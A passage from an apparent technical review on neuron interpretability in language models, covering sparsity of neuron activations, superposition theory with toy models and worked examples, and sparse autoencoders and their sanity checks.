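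Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. If the original loss were 2, a 2.9% rise would bring it to 2.058 and lower the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) from 13.5% to 12.8%. Removing all of these weak activations together therefore makes the model's predictions only slightly worse.

This matters for a neuron that fires at about 8 for one concept and about 5 for another, so its strongest firings show only the first. If the weaker firings barely affect the model, the second concept does not satisfy the third premise, and leaving it out would be reasonable.

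The experiment does not settle that for a particular neuron, because it ranks each activation against those of other neurons at the same token. An activation of 5 is weak for a neuron that often reaches 8, but it might be among the 320 strongest in its layer. Tigges and colleagues also looked at each neuron's own range and found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above their 97th percentile or below their 3rd. But over a million tokens, these two extremes contain 60,000 activations, so a concept that occurs at only 100 tokens could lie entirely within them.

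A small rise in average loss can also hide severe damage to a few predictions. A rise of 0.058 per token could mean that every prediction became slightly worse, or that 99% stayed the same while the loss on each of the others rose by 5.8, making the correct token about 330 times less likely. Tigges and colleagues' study includes work on "restoring reasoning with double-negative activations", the weak positive values that arise when both factors of a gated neuron are negative. This implies that removing weak activations harmed reasoning more than the small rise in loss would suggest.

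In Cammarata's examples, counting a neuron's weak firings would widen its concept but would not usually add an unrelated one. A neuron for Donald Trump fires weakly on MAGA hats and on people connected with him, and the Titanic neuron fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. When he considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons in the sets he examined most closely were not arbitrary mixtures, though he describes these samples as relatively small.

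### How many neurons a model needs

The 92.2% comes from a single model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the experiment on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, in which every neuron is available at every token, and six were mixtures of experts. The paper allowed loss to rise by at most 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep at each token to stay within that limit.

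In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons at each token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, from about 37,000 to 1.3 million, so the number needed rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
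| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The falling share supports the view that larger models are sparser. The rising number makes them harder to interpret, because an explanation of one prediction in the largest Gemma model could involve 286,000 neurons. If Shone and Dunlap's 1% applied to the 105,000 neurons that the largest OLMo model needs at a token, about 1,000 neurons would still be adding two unrelated concepts at every token. Their sample may not be representative of those neurons, so this is only an indication of scale.

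None of these counts measures polysemanticity. A larger model may need more neurons because it recognises more properties of each token, with a separate neuron for each property. It could also need few neurons per token while each one serves several unrelated functions in different texts. Sparsity makes the circuits around a neuron easier to trace, but counting the neuron's modes still requires tracing those circuits.

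The 92.2% figure also depends on which neurons one counts. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included it in the count, the share of active neurons the model kept rose from about 8% to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together, instead of layer by layer with the shared expert exempt, lowered the share needed for the same loss to 12%.

Neurons in experts look unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens that the router sends to their expert. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group replaced the router's sorting with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and found that the neurons looked almost as selective on the resulting groups of tokens. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens beforehand.

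The selectivity is still real. If the router never sends apologies to an expert, the model cannot use that expert's neurons for regret, even if they might respond to such text. But the result implies less about dense models, whose neurons receive every token. The group has not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the same explanation may not apply. The group is also preparing a study to test Cammarata's estimate of 90%.

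### The choice of texts

Another objection concerns the texts on which the neurons were studied. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response on the forum LessWrong, argues that researchers want interpretability chiefly so that they can explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour. A theory of neurons should therefore make correct predictions about unfamiliar text, and its success on familiar text says less. The post asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used, and suggests several kinds that would be a harder test:

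- patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt, such as observations from a randomly generated process;
- gibberish made of random words or phrases;
- "glitch tokens", which cause strange behaviour in some models;
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in the later stages of training;
- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and other malicious prompts.

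Bolukbasi and colleagues' findings on BERT support the general concern, and the effect of ablation also depends on the corpus. If a neuron contributes to both contracts and regret, removing it will not raise the loss on court filings that contain no regret. Removing weak activations could likewise hurt performance only a little on ordinary web text but much more on a puzzle the model has never seen.

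In Tigges and colleagues' synthesis test, a model writes new passages that make the neuron fire, so the test is not limited to existing text. But the model writes them from a description of the neuron, so the test can confirm a known meaning but is unlikely to uncover an unknown one. To find a second use, researchers need a search that does not start from the description. They could run the model being studied on the kinds of text that testingthewaters lists, collect the strong firings that the description does not predict, and ablate the neuron on those texts alone.

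## How more concepts than neurons can fit in one space

The fourth premise is that concepts share neurons because the model has more concepts than neurons. This requires a layer to represent more concepts than it has neurons while keeping those present in a given input identifiable. Superposition is the leading theory of how a layer could do this.

A space with d dimensions can hold only d directions that are all at right angles to one another, so in superposition some directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also requires that some method of reading the space recover each concept to a chosen accuracy. Without this condition, any set of overlapping directions would count as superposition, even if the concepts could not be told apart.

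### Nearly perpendicular directions

Allowing a small overlap creates far more room than allowing none. Let the overlap of two directions be their cosine similarity, which is 0 if they are perpendicular. In a space with many dimensions, two directions chosen at random are usually close to perpendicular, with an overlap of about 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions that is about 0.016. The chance that the overlap is larger than some limit ε, with either sign, is at most

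2e^(−dε²/2)

N directions form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that break the limit is less than N²e^(−dε²/2). If this is 1 or less, at least one choice of N directions contains no such pair. That is the case whenever

N ≤ e^(dε²/4)

The number of directions therefore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as long as the permitted overlap stays fixed. With a limit of 0.1, the formula guarantees room for these numbers of directions:

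| Dimensions | Directions |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 28,000 |
| 8,192 | 780 million |
| 12,288 | 22 trillion |

Elhage and colleagues cite a related result, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, as one reason to think that superposition is plausible.

Some overlap is unavoidable. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use a classical bound, according to which n directions in d dimensions must include a pair whose overlap is at least

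√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

For three directions in a plane, the bound is 0.5, which is the overlap between directions 120 degrees apart. When the number of directions n is much larger than the number of dimensions d, the bound is close to 1/√d.

### Interference and sparsity

A later neuron can read a concept by taking the dot product of the activation vector with the concept's direction. If every direction has length 1 and the concepts have strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, reading the first concept gives

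W₁ · (s₁W₁ + s₂W₂ + s₃W₃ + ...) = s₁ + s₂(W₁ · W₂) + s₃(W₁ · W₃) + ...

The first term is the correct answer, and the rest is interference. Each overlap may be tiny, but the errors add up when many concepts are active. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Ball and the Box* that the typical interference is about √(k/d) when k concepts are active in d dimensions and their directions are random. In 4,096 dimensions, it is about 0.05 with 10 active concepts and 0.16 with 100. At those levels, a reading near 1 still means that the concept is present, and a reading near 0 that it is absent. If all 28,000 concepts in the table were active at once, the interference would be about 2.6, too large for a reading to show whether a concept is present.

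Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a small share of the concepts is active at any one time. Sparsity also limits how many of the available directions a model can use. If each concept is active with a fixed probability p, adding concepts also adds active ones. Elhage and colleagues conclude from the theory of compressed sensing, which studies how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, that the number of recoverable concepts then grows only in proportion to d. It is at most of the order of

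d / (p × log(1/p))

Ignoring the constant factor, about 22 concepts can fit per dimension when each is active 1% of the time, and about 145 when each is active 0.1% of the time.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate what goes wrong when too many concepts are active at once. They represent red, green and blue by three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red, with a third of the full amount of red and no green or blue, lands on the point (1/3, 0). A salmon with all of the red and two thirds each of green and blue lands on the same point, so no method of reading the point could tell the two colours apart. If a colour may contain at most two of the three components, every point stands for a single colour, but then the model cannot represent salmon or white.

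Suppose each of n concepts is either on or off and has its own direction in a d-dimensional space. If the directions are well spread, a simple readout provably identifies the active concepts almost every time when up to about d/log n randomly selected concepts are active. The guarantee that it works for every possible selection covers only up to about √d active concepts.

### The toy model

These results show that superposition is possible, but not that training produces it. To find out, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to squeeze a list of concepts into fewer dimensions and recover it. Each input x lists the strengths of n artificial concepts. A concept's strength is zero with a set probability, called its sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network works in two steps:

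1. **Compress.** It computes h = Wx, where W has one column for each concept and fewer rows than columns. Column i is the direction of concept i.
2. **Recover.** It computes x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged and b holds one bias per concept.

Together these give

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product of the directions of concepts i and j. The diagonal entries carry each concept's own signal, and all the others carry interference. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the average of

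I₁(x₁ − x₁′)² + I₂(x₂ − x₂′)² + ...

where I₁, I₂ and so on are weights for how important each concept is. With five concepts of different importance and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the concepts were absent:

| Sparsity | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| 0% | The two most important concepts have perpendicular directions, and the other three are missing |
| 80% | The four most important concepts form two pairs with opposite directions, and the fifth is missing |
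| 90% | All five concepts are present, with directions that form a pentagon |

The same network without the ReLU never represented more concepts than it had dimensions. When two concepts' directions have a negative overlap, activating one gives the other a negative reading, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the active concept doesn't interfere with the other. A slightly negative bias lets the ReLU also remove the readings caused by small positive overlaps. The bias also shrinks the correct readings a little, and the network offsets this by making its direction vectors longer.

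Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same model with 10,000 equally important concepts, of which 50 were active on average. Narrow models represented only some of the concepts, though still more than they had dimensions, and gave the others vectors of almost zero length. Wider models represented more, until at a critical width they represented all of them. This width grows roughly as E × log(n/E), where n is the total number of concepts and E is the average number active, so it depends far more on E than on n.

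### Two concepts in one dimension

The smallest case shows why sharing pays. Suppose that a model has one dimension for two concepts, contracts and regret. Each is active with probability p, independently of the other, and then has a strength drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The model could keep contracts and drop regret, or it could store contracts as positive numbers and regret as negative ones:

h = x₁ − x₂

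x₁′ = ReLU(h) and x₂′ = ReLU(−h)

This is the toy model with W = (1, −1) and no bias. If only one concept is active, the readout is exact. With regret at 0.6 and contracts at 0, h is −0.6, and the readings are 0 for contracts and 0.6 for regret. If both are active, they partly cancel. With contracts at 0.7 and regret at 0.2, h is 0.5, and the readings are 0.5 for contracts and 0 for regret. Each reading is too low by 0.2, the smaller of the two strengths, so the total squared error is 2 × 0.2² = 0.08.

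The square of the smaller of two such random numbers averages

∫₀¹ t² × 2(1 − t) dt = 1/6

so the expected squared error when both concepts are active is 1/3. They are both active with probability p², which gives

error with sharing = p²/3

If the model drops regret, its best constant guess is the average strength, p/2. The expected squared error is then the average of the squared strength minus the square of the average:

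error with one concept dropped = p/3 − p²/4

The formula that Guo and colleagues derive for an unrepresented concept gives the same value. Sharing has the smaller error when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which simplifies to p < 4/7.

| p | Error with sharing | Error with one concept dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 0.8 | 0.213 | 0.107 |

When each concept is active 1% of the time, dropping one costs about 99 times as much as letting them share.

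The break-even point of 4/7 depends on these assumptions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* works through the same code for concepts that are either on or off. When both are on, h is zero and the readout misses both, which gives an expected error of 2p². Dropping one concept and always guessing "off" for it gives an expected error of p, so sharing is better when p is below 1/2. Guessing the dropped concept's average instead reduces that error to p − p², which lowers the break-even point to 1/3. In every version, sharing gives a lower error if the concepts are rare enough.

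The code also needs the ReLU, because the best linear readout recovers only half of each concept's variance, however rare the concepts are. In the on-off version, the ReLU readout recovers 99% of the variance at p = 0.01.

A gated neuron could represent this pair of concepts, using positive activations for one and negative activations for the other, but a plain ReLU neuron could not because its activation is never negative.

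### Six concepts in four neurons

Neurons that are only ever on or off can share in a different way. Give each of six concepts its own pair of neurons out of four:

| Concept | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Contracts | 1 and 2 |
| Regret | 1 and 3 |
| Korean text | 1 and 4 |
| Sport | 2 and 3 |
| Cookery | 2 and 4 |
| Computer code | 3 and 4 |

Each neuron is 1 if any of its three concepts is present, and 0 otherwise. The readout for a concept adds the values of its two neurons and computes ReLU(sum − 1), which is 1 only if both are 1.

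| Present in the text | Neurons 1 to 4 | Readouts that are on |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 1, 1, 0, 0 | Contracts |
| Regret | 1, 0, 1, 0 | Regret |
| Contracts and regret | 1, 1, 1, 0 | Contracts, regret, sport |
| Contracts and computer code | 1, 1, 1, 1 | All six |

Suppose four neurons represent six concepts, each assigned a different pair of neurons and read as present when both are active. When only one concept is present, the code makes no error. When two concepts that share a neuron are present, a third is also read as present, and when the two share no neuron, all six are. If each concept appears in 1% of texts, independently of the others, two or more appear together in only 0.15% of texts. If each appears in 20%, two or more appear together in 34%, which is too often for the code to be useful.

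Someone who recorded only neuron 1 would see it fire on contracts, regret and Korean text, which have no property in common, and would call it polysemantic. Contracts correspond to the pattern (1, 1, 0, 0) and regret to (1, 0, 1, 0), so neurons 2 and 3 distinguish the two. But setting neuron 1 to zero turns off the readouts for contracts, regret and Korean text and leaves the other three intact, so neuron 1 would pass the ablation test for all three concepts it fires on.

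The example resembles a code that Elhage and colleagues found by training a model. The compressed layer of their first model has no activation function and hence no privileged axes, so they added a ReLU to create neurons, and gave this version ten concepts and five neurons. When each concept was active at least half the time, each neuron represented one concept, and the model dropped the rest. At activity rates between about 20% and 50%, the three most important concepts kept their own neurons while three others shared the remaining two. At 4% or less, each concept had its own pair of neurons, and all ten fitted because five neurons form exactly ten pairs.

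### Why unrelated concepts should share

Overlapping concepts interfere most when they are active together. In the one-dimensional code, the expected error is q/3, where q is the probability that both concepts are active. If contracts and regret never occur together, q is 0 and sharing adds no error. If they always occur together, q equals p, and sharing is worse than dropping one of them, however rare they are.

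Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern in training. With two pairs of concepts and two dimensions, the toy model made the directions within each pair perpendicular if the two concepts always occurred together, and opposite if they never did. A larger model had 10 dimensions for two groups of ten concepts, and the concepts in each group always occurred together. The model made the directions within each group nearly perpendicular, so the overlaps were between concepts from different groups.

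The six-concept code shows the opposite only because its neurons are either on or off, so a neuron has the same value for two concepts as for one. Contracts and regret share a neuron and cause one false readout, while contracts and computer code share none and cause four. If contributions add up instead, neuron 1 has the value 2 when contracts and regret are both present. In an additive code with 100 neurons and one concept for every pair of neurons, two active concepts cause a total squared error of 100 if they share a neuron and 4 if they don't.

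The theory predicts that concepts are more likely to share a neuron if they rarely occur together, however similar they are. French and Korean are both languages, but they rarely appear at the same token, so they could share a neuron with little interference. Contracts and rent are less alike but often appear together. Dissimilar concepts are good candidates for sharing because most pairs of them rarely occur together. A neuron for French and Korean would fit the theory just as well as one for contracts and regret.

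Concepts that often occur together can also end up close to each other. When the toy model had too little room to make such concepts perpendicular, it placed them side by side. When they were active more often, it merged them into a single direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes later models by Prieto and colleagues in which correlated concepts help reconstruct one another and form clusters. How far apart a model keeps related concepts therefore depends on how much room it has and what its training rewards.

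### Storing concepts and computing with them

So far the model has only stored concepts and read them back. An MLP layer also computes new concepts from old ones. If x₁ is 1 for French text and x₂ is 1 for contracts, one neuron can detect French contracts:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

This formula gives 1 if both concepts are present and 0 otherwise, which is the logical operation AND. The readouts in the six-concept code use the same formula. The obvious method needs one neuron for each new concept, so the question is whether each neuron can instead help compute several.

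Elhage and colleagues tested this with a different function, the absolute value. A network can compute it exactly with two neurons per concept, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can handle 20 concepts. They trained a 40-neuron network on 100 concepts. When the concepts were usually active, every neuron responded to a single concept. The first polysemantic neurons appeared when each concept was active 10% of the time, and at 0.1% all 40 were highly polysemantic. At frequencies between these, many neurons had one main concept with a large weight and others with small weights. Such a neuron would look monosemantic to someone who looked only at its strongest activations.

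Some neurons in this network handled two inputs unequally. In a simplified version, a neuron computes a = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂/2), and the network adds a/2 to the first output and 2a to the second. When x₁ is 1, a is 2, so the first output correctly receives 1 but the second wrongly receives 4. When x₂ is −1, a is 0.5, so the second output correctly receives 1 and the first wrongly receives only 0.25. A second neuron, which fires for x₁, corrects the larger error by pushing the second output below zero, which the final ReLU turns into zero.

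Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that sharing can go much further. Their task is to compute the AND of every pair of m concepts when only a few concepts are active at once. Each neuron takes input from a random subset of the concepts and fires if at least two of them are present. The reading for "French contract" is the average output of all the neurons whose subsets include both French and contracts. Suppose there are 20 such neurons, and only one of them also takes input from regret. An English contract that expresses regret makes just that neuron fire, so the reading is 0.05 instead of the correct 0.

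If each input concept has its own axis, the number of neurons this requires grows only as a power of log m. If the inputs are in superposition, it grows roughly as √m. Errors build up when such layers are stacked, so Hänni and colleagues insert layers that reduce these errors. A deep network with d neurons per layer can then imitate a logical circuit with about d^1.5 concepts per layer.

They also proved that a suitable weighted sum of neurons can recover any pairwise AND from a wide enough layer with random weights. A researcher could therefore find "French contract" in a layer that has never learned it and does not use it.

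In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved a lower limit on the size of a network that computes with concepts in superposition. Their argument counts the tasks that the network must be able to perform. For example, 1,000 concepts form 499,500 pairs, and one task is to compute the ANDs of 10,000 chosen pairs in a given order. There are about 2^189,000 such tasks, and the network needs different weights for each, so its weights must hold at least 189,000 bits. At 8 bits per weight, that is about 23,600 weights, or a square matrix with 154 neurons on each side.

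In general, computing m new concepts takes at least about √(m log m) neurons, so n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n concepts. For 1,000 neurons, that is roughly 100,000 concepts, ignoring constant factors. Merely storing m concepts can take as few as log m dimensions. The exponential numbers in the table of directions are therefore a poor guide to how many concepts a layer can compute.

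The two proofs are compatible because they cover different cases. When Hänni and colleagues need far fewer than √m neurons, each input has its own axis and each AND has its own readout, so neither the inputs nor the outputs share space. Adler and Shavit require the inputs, neurons and outputs all to be in superposition, as they would be between two layers of a real model. They also give a construction that comes close to their limit. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), the construction reaches this higher capacity by applying a threshold after each stage, which stops errors from accumulating.

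Thresholds also affect how many dimensions a model needs for its inputs. Li and colleagues studied a layer that computes the AND of every pair of concepts from one stored vector, with a separate neuron for each pair. Without interference, a neuron's sum is the number of its two concepts that are active, so the natural threshold is 1.5. But far more pairs have one active concept than two, so false alarms are the bigger risk. When very few of the concepts are active, raising the threshold to almost 2 cuts the required number of dimensions to a quarter.

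These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Adler and Shavit report that one of their techniques, which assigns each output a set of neurons that overlaps with the sets for other outputs, later appeared in small trained networks. For another family of small networks, *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) and *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reach opposite conclusions. The second paper's conclusion applies to networks trained with a loss based on the fourth power of the errors, which penalises large errors more heavily than the usual squared loss.

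The proofs also assume that each concept is either on or off, and rarely on. Hänni and colleagues considered it an open question whether even a significant fraction of the concepts in real networks are rarely active. If many are active most of the time, interference would greatly reduce the number of concepts a layer can represent.

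## Splitting a shared neuron into separate directions

If concepts share neurons through superposition, each concept still has its own direction in the neuron space, and only a few of these directions are in use at any token. A researcher who found the directions could take a neuron that responds to both contracts and regret and split its activation into a part due to each. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) treats finding the directions as sparse dictionary learning, the search for a set of directions that can reproduce each activation vector as a sum of only a few of them.

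### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer that learns such a set of directions, known as a dictionary. Researchers run the language model on a large body of text, record a layer's activation vector x at many tokens, and train the autoencoder to reproduce x in two steps:

1. **Encode.** The encoder computes a strength for each direction in the dictionary, f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e). There are usually many more directions than x has entries.
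2. **Decode.** The decoder adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths, x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ... + b_d. Each direction d₁, d₂, ... has length 1.

Training adjusts the weights W_e, the biases b_e and b_d, and the directions to minimise the average of

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + ...)

The first term measures the error in reproducing x. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the directions in use, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two. Taking one entry of the decoder's sum gives the activation of a single neuron j:

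aⱼ ≈ f₁d₁ⱼ + f₂d₂ⱼ + ... + bⱼ

In the code with six concepts and four neurons, contracts turn on neurons 1 and 2, so their direction is (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0). Regret has the direction (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0), and Korean text has (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71). With no bias, the activation of neuron 1 is 0.71 times the sum of the strengths of these three concepts. On a contract, the strength of "contracts" is 1.41 and the other two are 0, so neuron 1's activation of 1 comes entirely from "contracts".

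The autoencoder learns these directions because of the penalty. It could also reproduce the contract's activations exactly by using the four neuron axes as its directions, but neurons 1 and 2 would each need a strength of 1. Their total of 2 is penalized more than the 1.41 for a single "contracts" direction.

### The 2023 ratings

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons of their one-block model. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 directions, and the team studied one with 4,096 most closely. One team member then rated both neurons and learned directions without knowing which was which, using samples from the whole range of activations, not only the strongest.

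The rating, out of 14, combined how confident he was in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it matched both the text and the tokens the unit promoted. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. He scored 412 activation ranges from 162 neurons and directions. The median neuron scored 0, while the median range for a learned direction scored 12.

A score of 0 means the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron, not that he found several unrelated concepts. One co-author made all the ratings, and they cover only one very small model. Learned directions also did better than neurons in an automated test, but by a smaller margin. The language model Claude was given a description of a unit and judged whether the unit promoted a particular token. It was right 74% of the time for learned directions and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

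Individual directions provide stronger evidence. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the direction is active. Removing the direction's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic. The direction has sizeable weights on at least 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activations match it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The theory of superposition predicts this kind of sharing.

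### Cleaner directions without superposition

An autoencoder can find cleaner directions than the neurons even without superposition, which requires more feature directions than dimensions. Bricken and colleagues found a single direction for base64 (a way of encoding data as text) in their smallest dictionary, which had exactly as many directions as the layer has neurons. Features that lie along a different set of axes from the neurons could explain such a result, as Solinsky and Pakhomov propose for polysemantic neurons in general.

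Larger dictionaries reproduced the layer better. The one with 4,096 directions preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and the one with 131,072 preserved 94.5%. This is consistent with the layer representing more than 512 concepts, but a larger dictionary can also fit the data better by dividing the same concepts more finely.

An autoencoder can also split a neuron that has only one meaning. Suppose a layer has three neurons, which detect obligations, legal documents and personal letters. A contract activates them as (1, 1, 0) and an apology as (1, 0, 1). Each concept has its own neuron, so there is no superposition. But if these are the only texts, the autoencoder can lower its sparsity penalty for each text from 2 to 1.41 by learning one direction for contracts and one for apologies. The obligation neuron then appears to respond to two unrelated concepts. A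 text about an unpaid debt that activated only the obligation neuron would reveal the mistake, because neither direction fits (1, 0, 0).

The same arithmetic applies to any two concepts that often occur together. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred directions in one dictionary that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics. They acknowledge the penalty may have merged two concepts, "the" and physics, that the model represents separately. But they suspect the model itself represents some of these combinations, because this helps it predict the next word more precisely.

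A neuron can also have several meanings that no autoencoder could separate. The team trained models in which only one neuron fires at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example that has one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in one context, the model can predict that token with certainty but must guess among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or 0.69. The neuron's activation is the same in both of those contexts, so an autoencoder cannot tell them apart.

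### Dependence on dictionary size

The number of parts an autoencoder splits a neuron into also depends on the size of its dictionary, which the researcher chooses. When Bricken and colleagues increased the dictionary from 512 to 4,096 directions, the single base64 direction became three. One fired mainly on letters, one on digits, and one on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384 directions in the dictionary, there were many more base64 directions.

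They conjecture that the model has clusters of closely related features, and that a small dictionary gives each cluster a single direction. If so, dictionaries of different sizes describe the same model at different levels of detail. They also think there may be no correct number of features. Either way, the size of a dictionary cannot show that a model has more concepts than neurons, because the researcher chose that size in advance. A larger dictionary also doesn't necessarily separate the concepts of interest, as Ait Hou and Hwa found with word meanings.

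### Interpretable directions in random networks

Autoencoders also find directions in networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. A language model described 100 directions from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge which tokens activated that direction. In the larger models, the scores for these judgments were often similar for trained and random networks.

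Text has its own structure, which a random network can preserve. A word starts from the same vector each time it occurs, so an autoencoder can learn a direction for it even if the network does nothing useful. When Heap and colleagues instead gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, the scores fell nearly to chance.

In random networks, most directions fired on one or a few distinct tokens at every depth, whereas in trained networks they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled their model's weights, many directions likewise responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. A direction for the word "sorry" is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the concept of regret, while one that fires on regret in many different wordings is harder to explain by the input alone.

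Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language models intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They fixed either the directions or the encoder weights at random values, or allowed each direction to move only slightly from a random start. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B. The last column shows how well researchers can change one fact, such as the country a city is in, without changing others. The two columns come from different types of autoencoder.

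| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

When an autoencoder's directions were kept close to their random starting values, descriptions of the directions predicted when they were active with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for a fully trained autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests cannot establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

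The closest match is weaker counterevidence than it seems, because its directions were not very random. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still allows an overlap of up to 0.6 with any perpendicular direction. Two random directions in Gemma's residual stream typically overlap by only about 0.02, so training could move each direction a long way towards a real feature. The versions with fully fixed parts did clearly worse on both measures in the table. But in a third test, predicting a text's topic or language from a single direction, fixed random directions did as well as trained ones.

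Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data with known directions. They built 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time, so superposition was present by design. When all the directions were equally common, one widely used type of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. Another type, which allows a fixed number of active directions per input, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, that type recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a layer fairly well with the wrong directions, even when separate directions exist.

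*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares such findings to a brain-scanning study in which standard methods detected responses to social situations in a dead salmon. It recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. For a shared neuron, the alternatives include a random network, a different set of axes, and a single concept that the autoencoder has split.

### Comparing distributions instead of counting overlaps

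Researchers also disagree about how to measure whether a direction represents a single concept more cleanly than a neuron does. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (EACL 2026), Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues first measured the overlap between concepts. For each concept, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation, then calculated what share of these appeared on every concept's list. For parts of speech in Gemma-2-2B, the share fell from about 38% in the model to 18% in an autoencoder with about 16,000 directions.

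Counting treats a unit that fires at 8 for one concept and 5 for another the same as a unit that fires at 8 for both. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore compare the whole distributions of activations. If p₁, ..., p_k are a unit's distributions for k concepts, M is their average, and H is entropy in bits, then

separability = √((H(M) − average of H(pᵢ)) / log₂ k)

The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For two normal distributions with means of 8 and 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the difference in entropy is about 0.76 bits, so the score is 0.87. Averaged over all units, autoencoders scored higher than the model on every dataset:

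| Dataset | Model | 16,000 directions | 65,000 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Named entities | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The higher scores helped the team suppress individual concepts more selectively. Their method multiplies each activation by the probability that it came from a different concept. In the example above, suppressing the first concept would reduce an activation of 8 to about 0.09 and leave an activation of 5 unchanged. In 38 of 40 comparisons, the method removed the target concept more selectively in the autoencoders than in the models.

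The scores are weaker evidence about polysemantic neurons. As in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, the model's units are coordinates of its hidden state, not MLP neurons. The measure also gives a score of 1 to any unit active for only one concept, which could include a direction that fires just once in the whole dataset. If 45% of the directions were active for only one news topic and the rest averaged 0.37, the same as the model's units, this rule alone would raise the directions' average to 0.65.

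A neuron can have a high separability score without having a single meaning. For example, a neuron with mean activations of 8 for one concept and 5 for another scores 0.87 but still responds to both.

### Neurons as a basis for circuits

Autoencoders became popular partly because researchers believed that a model's computations would involve too many neurons to follow. Arora, Wu and colleagues tested this belief in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML, 2026) by looking for circuits, small sets of units that account for a model's behaviour on a task.

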